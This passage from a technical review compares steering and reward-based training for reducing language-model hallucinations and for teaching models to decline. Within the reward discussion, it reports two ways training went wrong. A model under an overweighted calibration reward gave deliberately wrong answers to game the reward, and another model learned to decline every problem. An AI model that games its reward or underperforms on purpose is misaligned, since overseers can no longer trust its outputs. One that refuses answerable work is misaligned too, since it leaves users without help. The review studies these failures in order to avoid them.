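USteer improved every result, but Liu and colleagues say the differences are too small to be conclusive, given the number of questions. Over all four sets, Llama gained 2.6 percentage points with USteer and 2.1 with inference-time intervention. Liu and colleagues also chose α separately for each set, which requires some questions with known answers. With random sampling, USteer's gains on CommonsenseQA were consistent over five runs (for example, from 50.4% to 53.6% at temperature 0.2), so they were not due to luck in the sampling,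 although they could still be due to the choice of questions.

The gains were smaller in the largest model, Qwen3 32B, which gave 12 more right answers out of 3,023. The gains were also concentrated in the answers where the original model was least confident. Llama gained 6.7 points on the least confident quarter of its answers and an average of about 1.2 points on the rest.

Steering also changes the signals that an uncertainty filter uses. At temperature 1, USteer raised the average probability of Llama's tokens from 0.675 to 0.719 and reduced the number of distinct answers in five samples from 2.37 to 2.20. Some of that agreement must be on wrong answers, because accuracy was still below 50%. A developer who adds USteer to a system with such a filter should set the filter's threshold again.

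### Steering compared with flagging

Steering can increase the number of true answers, which withholding answers can't do, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In the earlier example, the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. If steering corrects 15% of the errors and makes 2% of the right answers wrong, users see 731 true answers and 269 false ones. With a filter at 80% coverage, they would see 620 true answers and 180 false ones. To reduce the false answers to 180, steering would have to correct 40% of the errors without making any right answers wrong.

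Steering has reached that level only on favourable tests. Inference-time intervention reduced Alpaca's failures on TruthfulQA by nearly half, whereas USteer reduced Llama's errors by about 5%. Steering also has less room to help as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, steering raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils.

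| | Steering | Flagging and withholding |
|---|---|---|
| True answers shown | More, if it corrects more than it spoils | Usually fewer |
| False answers shown | Fewer, by the net number corrected | Fewer, depending on the threshold |
| Coverage | Unchanged, unless the push causes refusals | Lower |
| Confident falsehoods | May correct some misconceptions; USteer may reinforce them | Missed by scores based on the answer probabilities |
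| Side effects | Can reduce other abilities and change the uncertainty scores | Leaves the model unchanged |
| Access | Activations, and usually labelled answers | Text alone is enough for consistency scores |
| Extra computation | From 2% to more than double per token in the tests of USteer | From almost none to many extra samples |

A developer with access to the activations can steer only the answers that an uncertainty score flags. USteer's results suggest that this would keep most of the gain from steering, since about 64% of Llama's improvement came from the least confident quarter of its answers. It would also avoid making confident right answers wrong, but would leave confident false answers uncorrected.

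## Training a model to answer truthfully or decline

Steering adjusts a model's activations every time it generates text. Training changes the weights once, so nothing extra has to run when a user asks a question. The model can also learn to say "I don't know" without a filter, but whether it does depends on what the developer rewards.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

To show the effect of giving points only for right answers, Kalai and colleagues compare two models that know the same facts. One declines when it is unsure, and the other always guesses. If both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and a guess is right 10% of the time, the cautious model scores 600 and the guesser 640, so the guesser ranks higher despite giving 360 false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding special tests for hallucination won't solve this while the main benchmarks still reward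 guessing, so the scoring of those benchmarks should change. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

Their alternative scoring rule uses a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability q of being right, then

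expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if q is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should decline. At 90%, the expected score is +0.6. Under this rule the cautious model still scores 600, while the guesser's score drops to 640 − 1,080 = −440.

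The rule works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a misconception will answer at any threshold below that. Using the penalty in training could help with such errors, because the reward depends on the answer key, not the model's confidence. A model that is repeatedly penalized on one kind of question can learn to decline it, even if it would give the same wrong answer every time.

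### Rewards for declining

In *reinforcement learning*, the software samples several answers to each training question, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. The main methods differ in their rewards:

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Target t in the prompt | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |
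| RLCR, with stated confidence c | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | No separate reward |
| CalibraRL, with average token probability c | 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² | −1 − 0.5c² | Between −0.5 and 0.5 |

TruthRL uses the simplest three-way reward. He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that with a fixed penalty of λ for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL's penalty is 1, so its threshold is 50%, and a developer who wants a different threshold has to train another model.

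A three-way reward can also teach a model to decline everything. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model ended up declining every training problem. With these rewards, a model that solves fewer than 40% of the problems earns more by declining than by trying. Once it declines almost every time, its samples contain too few right answers for it to learn to do anything else.

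Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(not wrong)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of P(right) falls without limit as P(right) approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems even when it declines nearly all of them. With c at 0.4, the same model finished training with 21% of problems solved and 58% declined.

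Arora and colleagues then trained each model to follow any of five levels of caution, which the prompt described in words. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, it got about 21 of every 100 right and 79 wrong, compared with about 18 right, 9 wrong and 73 declined at the most cautious setting.

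### Rewards for accurate confidence

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence, c, along with its answer. With correctness equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = correctness − (correctness − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how accurate a probability forecast is. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it gives its confidence as 0.6, but only 0.20 when it gives it as 1. In general, the highest expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

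Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that one can build rewards like RLCR's by adding up the threshold rule's scores over all thresholds below the stated confidence. Giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of 0.6 thus amounts to answering at every threshold up to 0.6 and declining at higher ones.

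Giving the Brier term too much weight can reward deliberate errors. If the term counts double, a model with a chance p of being right can expect a reward of at most p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues observed this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On the hardest questions in a set with some source passages removed, its accuracy was 21.0% after right-or-wrong training, 20.3% with the standard RLCR reward and 9.6% with the doubled term. On a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero, while the standard reward reduced it by about two percentage points. Of the schemes that don't reward deliberate errors, right-or-wrong training left the model the most overconfident.

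### Confidence targets in the prompt

If a model could follow a threshold stated in the prompt, each user could choose how cautious it should be. Explicit Risk Thresholding was an earlier attempt to train this ability with the t/(1 − t) penalty, but the model behaved the same at every threshold. He et al. trace the failure to the training algorithm, which subtracts the average reward for a question's sampled answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

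Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong. At a target of 0.5 the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both sets become 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only when a group of samples includes right answers, wrong answers and refusals. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

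Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. To stop large penalties from dominating, it also multiplies all the rewards at target t by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. This reduces rewards and penalties in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

He and colleagues tested RLEC on eight sets of maths, science and factual questions. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the 90% requested. That works out to roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one.

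When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, a 30-billion-parameter model met its accuracy targets almost exactly, but it failed on difficult factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. This shortfall implies that only about 9% of its answers were right. It declined more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves few questions that the model could identify as answerable.

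They also compared RLEC with RLCR, using a filter that withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the target. At the same coverage, the two had similar error rates. RLEC could reach lower coverage and respond to steps of 0.01 in the target, whereas RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 0.1.

### Rewards built from uncertainty scores

A developer can also use an uncertainty score during training. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to TruthRL's three-way reward. The first uses a token-probability score, the average probability of the answer's tokens, to penalise confident errors more. A wrong answer with an average of 0.95 gets a reward of −1.45, compared with −1.13 for one with an average of 0.5.

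The second change makes the reward for declining depend on how many of the model's other answers to the same question were right and how many were wrong. Suppose eight samples contain two right answers, four wrong ones and two refusals. If every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half is now 77%. Each refusal then receives a reward of 0.5 × (2 × 0.77 − 1) = 0.27. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the reward would be −0.27.

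Removing the token-probability penalty lowered the average accuracy of the answers given only slightly, from 68.7% to 67.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 65.2% to 64.5% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train a model to predict a consistency score from a single answer:

1. Sample several answers to each training question, convert them to embeddings, and compute an entropy that measures how widely the embeddings are spread.
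2. Using answers marked right or wrong, fit a curve that converts this entropy into a probability of error.
3. Show the model a question with one answer, and have it reason about its uncertainty and then state a probability of error. The reward is 1 minus the difference between the stated probability and the one from the curve, with differences under 0.05 counted as 0.05.

The answers stay fixed during training, so the method can improve only the stated uncertainty. Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on trivia-style questions and also tested it on the maths problems in GSM8K. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

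| Training | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration, but the Brier reward ranked answers slightly better. This may be because the Brier reward uses the answer key directly, while an error that the model repeats in every sample has low entropy, so the entropy target trains the model to report low uncertainty for it. On GSM8K, the calibration error was 3.2%, but the model had only a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

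### More true answers or fewer attempts

Several of these studies report accuracy only on the questions the model answered, which can rise just because the model declines more often. The next table, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures, covers all the questions, including those the model declined. The model is Llama 3 8B, given five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question. *R-Tuning* trains the model on example answers that include refusals, without reinforcement learning. The TruthRL results come from Zhang and colleagues' own run of that method.

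| Method | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to answer only if confident | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 51.1% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 22.3% | 14.0% | 63.7% | 49.9% | 15.9% | 34.2% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 68.3% | 18.9% | 12.8% |
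| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 15.0% | 24.1% |

The model trained with right-or-wrong rewards gave the most true answers and almost never refused to answer, as expected from the guessing argument. The other trained models made fewer errors than the untrained one.

CalibraRL gives fewer wrong answers than TruthRL because it attempts fewer questions. Per 100 questions, it gave 7.3 fewer wrong answers and 7.2 fewer right ones on Natural Questions, and 3.9 fewer wrong answers and 7.4 fewer right ones on TriviaQA. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, TruthRL scores higher on TriviaQA, with 49.4 points per 100 questions to CalibraRL's 45.9. If a wrong answer loses three points, CalibraRL scores higher, with 16.0 to 11.7.

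RLEC also evidently taught the models when to decline without adding to what they could answer. When He and colleagues set the target to zero, so that the model answered everything, the 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after right-or-wrong training. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

Training can increase the number of successes in some settings. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle game in which uncovering a mine ends the game. A reward for stopping safely raised its success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered its error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that caution led the model to safer positions from which it could still finish. Caution can't help in this way on an ordinary factual question, which has no later moves.

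Teaching a model facts it lacks is difficult. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. They note that training on human preferences has led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, probably because the models had often seen the correct version too.

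The main comparisons omit an obvious alternative to training, which is to put a threshold on an uncertainty score from the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues tested an untrained model that could decline on its own, but they didn't filter its answers by token probability. Arora and colleagues and He and colleagues applied thresholds only to confidence scores from models already trained with RLCR. Jenane and colleagues didn't report the AUROC of the entropy score that their model was trained to predict. The most useful missing test would filter answers from the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, using sequence probability or a consistency score, and compare the results at the same coverage with those of the models trained to decline.

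Training a model to decline carries over to questions from other datasets to some extent. Arora and colleagues trained on maths alone, then tested on AbstentionBench, which contains unanswerable questions about subjects such as history and medicine. They measured F1, which combines the share of refusals that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. F1 rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. Transfer was less consistent for CalibraRL. After training on TriviaQA, the model gave 9.7 points more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, but 1.4 points fewer on HotpotQA. Training directly on each of those datasets gave margins of 14.4 and 5.1 points, respectively.

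### How training changes the scores

A model that has learned to decline can still make errors, so a developer may want to filter its answers too. But training changes the probabilities and samples that a filter uses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied Olmo 3's answers were after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the distance between the answers' embeddings. Olmo 3's developers have released the 7-billion-parameter model at every stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

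| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on examples written by only two other models, which may explain the sharp drop in diversity at the first stage. Turning off its reasoning did not restore it.

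Less variety can help or hurt error detection. A consistency score will work better if right answers become more alike while wrong ones stay scattered, but it will miss more wrong answers if those also become alike. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers that the model no longer gives. On the maths tasks, however, 57–64% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers.

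The voting results suggest that both happen. On GSM8K, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think version's by only 0.4, mainly because the Think version was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, voting reduced every model's accuracy, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception the question was meant to test.

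Instruction tuning may reduce variety more in larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured the semantic entropy of features such as setting and genre in stories written by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The entropy rose with size in base models but fell in instruction-tuned models. Stories have no right answer, so this doesn't show that larger models repeat more of their factual errors.

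Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues tested uncertainty scores as error detectors. Simhi and colleagues came closer in *HACK*, where they compared Mistral 7B before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, a larger share of the model's errors on known questions counted as certain by semantic entropy, even with a new threshold, while the results for first-token probability were mixed. At least for this model, tuning seems to have made semantic entropy, a consistency score, worse at catching such errors.

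Training a model to decline can also raise the token probabilities of the answers it still gives. Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL reduced Llama 3's calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.318 to 0.193. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 0.75 to 0.88, calculated by adding the calibration error to its accuracy. Calibration would then have improved because the model stopped answering many questions it used to get wrong, even though its confidence in the remaining answers rose. A threshold chosen before training would withhold too few of the new model's answers. The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, because the model now declines many of the questions on which its uncertainty was clear.

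### Refusals and errors in frontier models

Commercial models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures each model's "hallucination rate" with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and the developers have since released newer models.

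The rate is most likely the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. It can't be a share of all questions, because the same page lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, and the two figures add up to more than 100%. The page's claim that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every true one comes from dividing the rate by the accuracy, which is valid only if both are shares of the same total. The accuracy figures also look doubtful, since they are about 57% for all three models.

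If each model got half of the questions right, then at these rates GPT-5.5 would answer 43% of all questions wrongly, Gemini 25% and Claude 18%. The differences would come entirely from how often each model declined to answer.
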